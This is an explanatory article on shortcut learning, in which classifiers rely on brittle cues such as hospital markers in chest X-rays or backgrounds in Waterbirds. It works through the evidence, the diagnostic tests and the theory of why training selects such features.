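# Brittle Predictive Features: Why Models Fail Under Distribution Shift in High-Dimensional Inputs

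## What makes a predictive feature brittle

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel". It learns from correctly labelled examples and uses whatever patterns in the input help to predict the label. Some of these patterns hold everywhere, but brittle features predict the label only in the training data, or flip when someone alters the input very slightly. A model that depends on brittle features can pass every routine check and still fail in use, as happened with chest X-ray classifiers that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

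Much of this is commonly called shortcut learning, a name that comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper grouped failures that researchers had studied separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated signals). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) still describes communities that work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own work.

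### How training selects a rule

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats learning as measuring many candidate prediction rules on some data and selecting one that does well. For a neural network, the candidates are all the possible settings of its internal numbers, and training moves through them in small steps instead of trying them one by one.

A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. Ideally training would minimise the risk, meaning the average loss over everything the data source could produce. Nobody knows that full distribution, though, and as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, practitioners have only samples from it. So they minimise the average loss on the samples:

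f̂ = the rule f with the smallest (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training inputs and yᵢ is its label. This is empirical risk minimisation, which is what "ordinary training" means. The formula has no term for why an input has its label, so any pattern that lowers the average is worth using, whatever its origin.

A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) gives examples from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. One feature returns 0 for red and 1 for green, and another returns 0 for digits below five and 1 for the rest. A network can learn such functions without anyone programming them in, and most features in real networks have no name.

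A core feature's relationship to the label holds in every setting of interest. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training distribution but not in some setting where people will use the model. Whether a feature is core or a shortcut therefore depends on what the model is for. Grass is a shortcut for a cow detector that will be used on beach images, but it may be a good cue if all the images come from a camera fixed over one meadow.

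### Two cues, and a test that cannot separate them

Suppose each input carries two yes-or-no cues and the two labels are equally common. Cue A matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. Cue B matches it 98% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time elsewhere, which is no better than chance. On 10,000 training examples, a rule that follows A makes about 1,000 errors and a rule that follows B makes about 200, so training picks the rule that follows B.

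If cues A and B err independently, a model gains nothing by combining them. They disagree in 11.6% of cases, with B right in 9.8% and A right in 1.8%, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to use B alone.

Developers normally check a model on held-out examples, which they split off at random from the same data. This check catches rules that fit the training examples by luck, since those rules do badly on fresh examples. Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer by a single shot, because with enough poor archers, one of them will hit the bullseye by luck. Cue B passes the check because its accuracy is not due to luck. It is right 98% of the time in the held-out examples too, but in the new setting the model scores 50%. A larger test set would only measure the 98% more precisely. A developer who used this check to choose between the two rules would keep B and discard the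 one that scores 90% everywhere.

Adding a little data from the new setting does not help much either. If a fraction q of the training examples come from that setting, and nothing in an input reveals its setting, B's hit rate across the training set falls to (98 − 48q)%, which is below A's only when q exceeds one sixth.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST to produce this situation in a real network. The digit agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour agreed 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, far below chance. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.0% on the test data.

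The same happens with text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé et al., 2026) inserted marker words into Amazon book reviews so that the marker agreed with the label ("helpful" or "unhelpful") in 70% of one half of the training reviews and 90% of the other. Accuracy was 81.4% on held-out reviews like those in training, but 11.7% when the relationship between marker and label was reversed.

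Both experiments plant the cue and add noise to the labels so that the core feature cannot easily predict better than the cue. They show what training does when a shortcut is more predictive than the core feature, but not how often this happens in real data. A second experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues is slightly more realistic. It used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession, though the team strengthened that correlation for training and reversed it for the test. Ordinary training scored 28.3% on average for pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse, probably because the model relies more on gender when the rest of the biography gives less information about the profession.

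A model can learn a shortcut even when it predicts no better than the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes here. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

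D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In what they call structural failures, the shortcut improves prediction, so the most accurate model must use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In underspecified problems, several rules do equally well on held-out data, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found that networks differing only in their random seed could score alike on the ordinary test and quite differently under stress tests. Cue B is a structural case, and the stars and moons are an underspecified one. The distinction matters in practice because a model for an underspecified problem can use a sound rule without losing test accuracy.

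Randomly splitting the data destroys evidence about which features are brittle. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that MNIST's compilers shuffled the data to make the training and test sets similar. If the sources had been kept separate, a cue whose reliability varied between writers would have been noticeable.

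### Which shifts expose a shortcut

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a convenient way to sort the possibilities. They describe an input x as core features plus attributes a, such as background or colour, and use Bayes' theorem to break the probability of label y into three factors:

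P(y | x) = P(core | y) / P(core) × P(a | y, core) / P(a | core) × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which are assumed to be stable. The second is the information the attributes add once the core features are known, and it is the source of shortcuts. The third is how common the label is.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, turn the same idea into a definition. They split an input z into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, that meet two conditions:

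- in training, z_spurious and the label y are dependent given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious and y are independent given z_core.

The spurious part carries extra information about the label during training but none afterwards. Cue B, for example, helps predict the label in training even when A is already known, but elsewhere it is noise.

Taken literally, the definition leaves out cues that reverse. In the Colored MNIST test set, colour is wrong 90% of the time, which makes it highly informative to anyone who knows to invert it. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, use a wider condition that covers this case. They speak of correlation shift when a non-causal feature occurs in both settings but the probability of a label given that feature differs between them. The link may weaken, vanish or reverse. With p for the training distribution and q for the new one, their measure for a feature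 z with discrete values is

D = ½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

For cue B this is 0.48, and it would be 0.96 if B went from 98% right to 98% wrong. Correlation shift exposes a shortcut directly because it changes the correlation between the cue and the label, which is the only thing the shortcut relies on.

A change in label frequencies alone does not make a feature brittle. Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from half to a tenth. If a cue is right 98% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, a rule that follows it is still 98% accurate.

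A change in group proportions can be a correlation shift by itself, depending on how the groups are defined. If the groups are age bands and cue B is equally reliable in each, resizing them doesn't change B's overall reliability. But suppose the groups are the four combinations of label and cue B. In training, the two groups where cue and label match hold 49% of the examples each, and the two where they clash hold 1% each. If all four groups become equal in size, B's accuracy falls from 98% to 50%, even though no new kind of input has appeared.

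The ordinary test set contains evidence of the brittleness in its 2% of clashing examples. The rule that follows B gets all of them wrong, but its average accuracy of 98% hides these failures. Its worst-group accuracy, the score on whichever group the model handles worst, would be 0%. To compute that score, though, someone must first suspect the cue and sort the examples by it.

An accuracy drop is harder to interpret under what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift, where the new setting contains feature values absent from training. For example, a model trained on photographs may be tested on cartoons. Accuracy may drop even if the model uses only core features, because they appear in an unfamiliar form, so a drop alone is poor evidence of a shortcut.

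In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) studied why detectors of synthetic speech perform worse on recordings from outside their benchmarks. They altered one property of the recordings at a time. Padding the recordings with four seconds of silence or noise changed performance the most, even though it left the traces of synthesis in the speech untouched. They concluded that the detectors were using the stretches without speech. That seems plausible, but the padding was far longer than the silences in the training data, so some of the drop may come from the padding being unfamiliar.

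### Input dimension

The input dimension is the number of values in one input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for a total of 150,528. The speech detectors of Rubio and colleagues take 64,600 values for about four seconds of sound.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. DistilBERT, the small model used in the book-review experiment, uses 768 numbers per token, so a 200-token review becomes 153,600 numbers, about as many as the image.

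Networks then transform these numbers layer by layer, producing intermediate values called activations. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer and have their own dimension. Grunenwald and colleagues averaged DistilBERT's activations over all the tokens of a review and trained only a final layer on the result. The input to that layer therefore had dimension 768 for every review, regardless of length.

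An input can hold far fewer separate facts than it has dimensions. In an image, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and a cow occupies thousands of them. But each dimension is still a place where a small change can be made.

### Tiny changes and new settings

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. In one common version, the attacker looks for a list of changes δ to an input x with label y, none larger than a limit ε, such that the model no longer outputs y for x + δ. For an image, ε can be so small that a person sees no difference. Text has no exact equivalent because tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to swap a letter or a word, or perturb the activations instead. A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label but such a change can reverse it. Image classifiers can learn from non-robust features alone.

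The literature often conflates adversarial brittleness with the failures described above. Li and colleagues find no agreed definition of a shortcut and list three in use: a feature that works on familiar data and fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that is adversarially brittle. The first two concern the link between feature and label, while the third concerns how far the input has to move before the feature changes its value. A feature can have one of these weaknesses without the other. Grass stops predicting cows at the beach, even though no faint edit turns a meadow into a desert. Conversely, a faint texture might mark one class of object in every photograph, yet a slight edit could erase it.

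A single feature can be vulnerable to both a change of setting and an adversarial attack, depending on the function the network actually computes. For example, a network's internal test for grass may respond to pixel patterns far subtler than a meadow. Such a feature would fail on photos taken at a beach, where there is no grass, and on photos in which an attacker has altered those patterns.

Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a worst-case test on out-of-distribution data, tailored to one model. Perturbed images do form their own distribution, but an attacker keeps each change small, whereas a new camera or country alters inputs much more and without targeting any model. Defending against one kind of change gives little assurance about the other. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, robustness to adversarial changes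 did not carry over to distribution shift.

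## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in their equipment, their image processing and the share of their patients who are ill. An X-ray carries traces of the equipment and processing, so a classifier trained on X-rays from several hospitals can use those traces to estimate how likely a patient is to be ill. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented this in networks trained to detect pneumonia.

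### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The team used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that always answers "no pneumonia" is right for 98.8% of NIH images. A better measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

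| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital networks each did worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Their smaller drops at Indiana could be chance, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on both sources seemed far better than either, scoring 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but it scored only 0.815 at Indiana.

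Within each hospital, the network trained on both detected pneumonia about as well as the networks trained on a single hospital, with an AUC of 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. Its pooled score is higher because about 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from NIH. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three quarters of these pairs, the patients were at different hospitals, and a network can usually rank them correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

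The pooled score alone doesn't prove that the network used this shortcut. The Mount Sinai network was trained without any NIH images and still reached 0.862 on the pooled data. Pooling benefits any model that generally assigns higher scores to Mount Sinai images, including one that correctly detects more disease there.

Recognising the hospital was certainly easy. A separate network named the source correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, which varied by site. Covering the tokens would probably not have hidden the source, though. When the team divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each identified NIH with at least 95% certainty. (These regions aren't fully independent, because each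 value deep in a network also draws on the surrounding image.)

Similar clues existed inside a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai images came from an inpatient or the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia rates differed too, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

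### How a disease rate turns a mark into a predictor

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 images each. Technicians at hospital A put a metal token in the corner of every image, and those at hospital B never do.

| | Hospital A (token) | Hospital B (no token) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With pneumonia | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Without pneumonia | 700 | 980 | 1,680 |
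| Pneumonia rate | 30% | 2% | 16% |

Within either hospital, the token has no relationship with pneumonia, because every image from A has one and no image from B does. Mixing the two hospitals' images creates a relationship, because an image with a token then has a 30% chance of showing pneumonia, compared with 2% for an image without one.

Training favours a network that learns this. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A network that predicts a 16% probability for every patient has an average loss of 0.44. If it predicts 30% when it finds a token and 2% otherwise, the loss falls by a fifth, to 0.35, before it has learned anything about lungs. The token alone gives an AUC of 0.76 on the mixed images and 0.5 within each hospital.

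The network can then combine the token with what the lungs show. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, so that seeing it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. At hospital A the odds go from 300:700 to 1,200:700, a probability of 63%. At hospital B they go from 20:980 to 80:980, or 7.5%. Both probabilities are correct for the hospitals where the network learned them. But if a third hospital used tokens and had a pneumonia rate of 2%, the network would report 63% for a patient whose real chance is 7.5%. At a hospital with no tokens and a 30% rate, the network would underestimate the risk and miss cases. This is correlation shift, and it can happen even if pneumonia looks the same at every hospital.

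Zech and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
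| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did as well at Indiana as at home. As the rates diverged, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. The scanners and hospitals were the same in all five groups, so unfamiliar equipment at Indiana can't explain why the gap appeared only when the rates differed. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The lower Indiana scores also suggest that networks with a strong shortcut learned less about lungs, but there were so few cases that the uncertainty ranges for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

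### COVID-19 detectors built from two sources

In early 2020 there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and many teams took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In the two-hospital table, this corresponds to a disease rate of 100% in one column and 0% in the other, so any feature that identifies an image's source also predicts its label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what the models had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

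The researchers built their first dataset in the common way, combining 408 positive images from a GitHub collection, which volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second was meant to be cleaner, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain: 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other.

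Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on its held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on its held-out images and poorly on external ones. The two halves of that dataset still differed, even though they came from the same region.

The team checked other explanations for the drop. It was just as large with simpler networks. The definition of a positive case might also have differed between the datasets. Published figures tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. But the drop persisted when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

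To find which parts of the images mattered, the researchers made saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output. Their method gradually changes a reference image into the patient's image and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left/right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

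A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually switched their predictions on the redrawn images. Because the network made all these changes at once, the test didn't show which ones caused the switch.

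In one pair of chest X-rays, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative, the researchers manually swapped the left/right markers. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its odds about 700-fold. Edits to a few images show that the markers can determine the network's prediction, but not how often this happens.

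The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that at least one such model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### What each test can miss

Testing at an outside hospital exposes only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at outside hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If either cue is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, it raises the networks' scores on both. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared at outside hospitals and some of the rest probably came from cues like these.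 This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much these cues contributed.

Chest drains cause a similar problem. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so at almost any hospital a classifier can find many collapsed lungs by finding the drain. It may then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still describes the drain as a typical shortcut and cites similar findings for recent models that learn from both images and text.

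An outside test can also miss a shortcut because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If every image at the new hospital has a token, the token raises every patient's score and hardly changes the ranking. The AUC can stay high while the predicted probabilities are badly wrong, so a tester also needs to compare them with actual disease rates.

Another approach is to mask the anatomy. If a classifier still separates sick from healthy patients when the lungs are blacked out, information about the label must lie elsewhere in the image. A drop in the score is ambiguous, because the classifier wasn't trained on X-rays with the lungs blacked out. Masking also can't reveal a cue that lies within the lungs, such as the contrast or sharpness of the whole image, and the outline of the mask can reveal the patient's size or position. Masking everything except the lungs during training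 is a possible remedy, but it has the same problems. *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification* reports better results from penalising a network for features that reveal which dataset an image came from. In the best case, this raised the AUC on unseen data by 0.13.

Predicting the site from the image shows that a cue is available, but not that a disease classifier uses it. In Zech and colleagues' balanced group, the two hospitals still had different scanners and tokens, but these differences did not help predict disease, and the classifier's score was similar at Indiana. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a narrower test that uses networks limited to detecting one property each, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found both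 shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets may contain other shortcuts that it did not test for.

Where hospitals keep good records, researchers can also compare patients scanned under the same conditions. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a hip-fracture detector did no better than chance after the researchers controlled for factors such as scanner type and manufacturer.

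Editing a single cue gives the most direct evidence that a classifier relies on it. But researchers have to suspect the cue first, and the edit can leave its own traces, which is why DeGrave and colleagues needed the random patches. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to make such edits to chest X-rays.

### Auditing the data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. The work appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

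Utility is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the two-hospital example, H(Y) is the 0.44 loss of a network that ignores the token, and H(Y | A) is the 0.35 loss of one that uses it. The token's utility is therefore about 0.09 before the team adjusts for chance and scale. Detectability is how well a network can identify the attribute from the image. When a disease affects the image, a network could guess the hospital partly by recognising the disease. To prevent this, the team trains separate networks for patients with each label.

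In 25,331 skin lesion images, image height, image width and year had the highest combined utility and detectability. Age was nearly as useful for predicting cancer but much harder to detect. Skin colour was moderately detectable and had no utility. The team had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the networks must have picked up some other trace of the original size, probably from the camera or the clinic.

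To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark that was about as useful for prediction and trained a classifier. They then reversed the mark's link to cancer, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the mark was perfectly visible and its link to cancer was completely reversed.

G-AUDIT can only check attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&Health gives the example of a clinic that often put rulers in its photographs, which might lead a classifier to associate rulers with cancer. Rulers were not among the attributes in the published skin audit, so they could show up only indirectly, through attributes such as the year or image size. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin classifier that gave 40% more false positives when doctors' markings were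 visible. Experts also have to judge whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to correct for shortcuts, including on chest X-rays where the patient's sex was the potential shortcut. The best results came from repeating examples of rare combinations of disease and shortcut while also penalising the network for mixing the features of the two. Repetition needs at least a few examples of these rare combinations, and the typical COVID-19 dataset had none. Even a few may not be enough, because Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of such examples made it unreliable to choose between corrected models. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended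 preventing the problem during data collection by having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

### Different patients and equipment

A classifier can do worse at a new hospital without having used any shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one network only on NIH images, which all came from one hospital, so the hospital's identity could not help it predict pneumonia. Its AUC still fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The drop must have another cause, such as a shortcut based on department within the NIH or a difference in patients or labels.

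Both kinds of difference were large. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unwell to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

The size of the performance drop also depends on the measure used. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across four large public datasets. The best AUCs in internal tests ranged from 0.848 to 0.944, and every design performed worse on other datasets. The largest drops, of up to 0.411, were in a measure that depends on precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. Precision falls when a disease is rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay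 the same. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones has a precision of 77% where 30% of patients are ill, but 14% where 2% are. Some of the reported drop could therefore come from different disease rates.

One way to allow for harder or easier patients is to have radiologists read the same images. *CheXternal* (2021) did this for eight models trained at Stanford, using 420 X-rays from the NIH. The models matched or beat the radiologists, which the paper contrasts with the failure Zech and colleagues had reported. The result doesn't rule out a shortcut that worked at both hospitals.

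COVID-19 detectors can also transfer. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets, whose patients and scanner manufacturers were entirely different. Using the same cut-off for a positive answer everywhere, the model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases, both in its own hospital system and in the outside datasets. The outside data came from UW Health, BIMCV and MIDRC, the same three sources in which the single-property detectors found no sharpness or contrast shortcut, so at least those two cues are unlikely to explain the model's success there.

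## Waterbirds: why training prefers the background to the bird

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label of every picture, so it is clear which features are core, whereas in chest X-rays this is open to debate. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which has become a standard test for shortcuts. A network trained on it can classify birds well and still make mistakes because of the background.

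### Four groups of pictures

The team started with bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

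The table combines the group sizes in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) with test results for an ordinarily trained network from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only rule | Accuracy of the network |
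|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.5% |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95.0%) and misclassifies every image in the two minority groups. The network does much better on those groups, so it must use the bird to some extent. But it correctly classifies 96.5% of waterbirds on water and only 72.9% of those on land, and the background is the only systematic difference between those two groups.

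Average accuracy hides most of this. The network in the table scores 98.1% when the four groups are weighted by their share of the training set, but 91.2% on the balanced test set. Even getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower the weighted average by only 1.2 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The network fitted every training image, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy varies a good deal with the details of training, and other teams report 70% to 75% for ordinary networks.

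This preference is harder to explain than the one in the example of cues A and B, where the shortcut predicted better than the core feature. A rule that uses only the bird would classify 100% of the training images correctly, compared with 95% for a rule that uses only the background. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, the problem is underspecified, so something other than accuracy determines which rule training selects.

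### Why small weights matter

Much of the theory uses linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results to get a score. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is y times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right.

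Mathematicians have shown that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a linear rule can separate, its weights keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. The max-margin classifier is the rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, where size is measured by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training can therefore favor a shortcut that is no more accurate than the alternative if using it allows smaller weights overall.

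A linear model is a reasonable starting point for Waterbirds, even though neural networks aren't linear. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the simplest task in which a linear classifier uses a background it doesn't need. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers. The bird value equals the label, +1 or −1. The background value matches the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. With weights w_bird and w_bg, the max-margin classifier must satisfy

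w_bird + w_bg ≥ 1 for pictures where bird and background match,
w_bird − w_bg ≥ 1 for pictures where they clash.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_bird = 1 and w_bg = 0. The classifier ignores the background even if p is 99%, as long as the training set contains some clashing pictures. So this model is too simple to reproduce the failure, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two things it leaves out.

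The geometric skew arises because some birds are harder to recognise than others. When the team fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights had to get larger as they added training examples. They suspect this is because a larger sample contains more hard examples. A small minority group would then contain few hard examples and need only small weights.

Suppose the hardest bird on a matching background has a value of only 0.5 in the direction of its label, while the hardest bird on a clashing background has a value of 2. The conditions become

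0.5 w_bird + w_bg ≥ 1,
2 w_bird − w_bg ≥ 1.

A classifier with no weight on the background needs w_bird = 2, so its weight vector has length 2. The max-margin classifier has w_bird = 0.8 and w_bg = 0.6, a vector of length 1. The background raises the scores of the hard birds in the majority group, and the birds in the minority group are easy enough to outweigh the misleading background. But a new bird with a value of 0.5 on a clashing background has a score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 in the direction of its label, so the classifier misclassifies it.

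Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority examples from the bird alone, divided by the length needed to classify all the examples that way. If the background value is always +1 or −1, then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_bg ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.25, so the background weight must lie between 0 and 3. The bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. At a weight of 1, reversing the background lowers a margin by 2. When the two groups are equally demanding, r approaches 1 and the background weight must approach 0.

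The statistical skew arises because training stops long before it reaches the max-margin classifier. In the original task with two values per picture, all examples have the same loss at the start, so the majority dominates the first update. If p is 95%, that update moves the background weight 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as far as the bird weight. Only the clashing examples pull it back. With the slightly simpler loss e^(−m), the two pulls balance when

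p e^(−w_bg) = (1 − p) e^(w_bg), so w_bg = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)).

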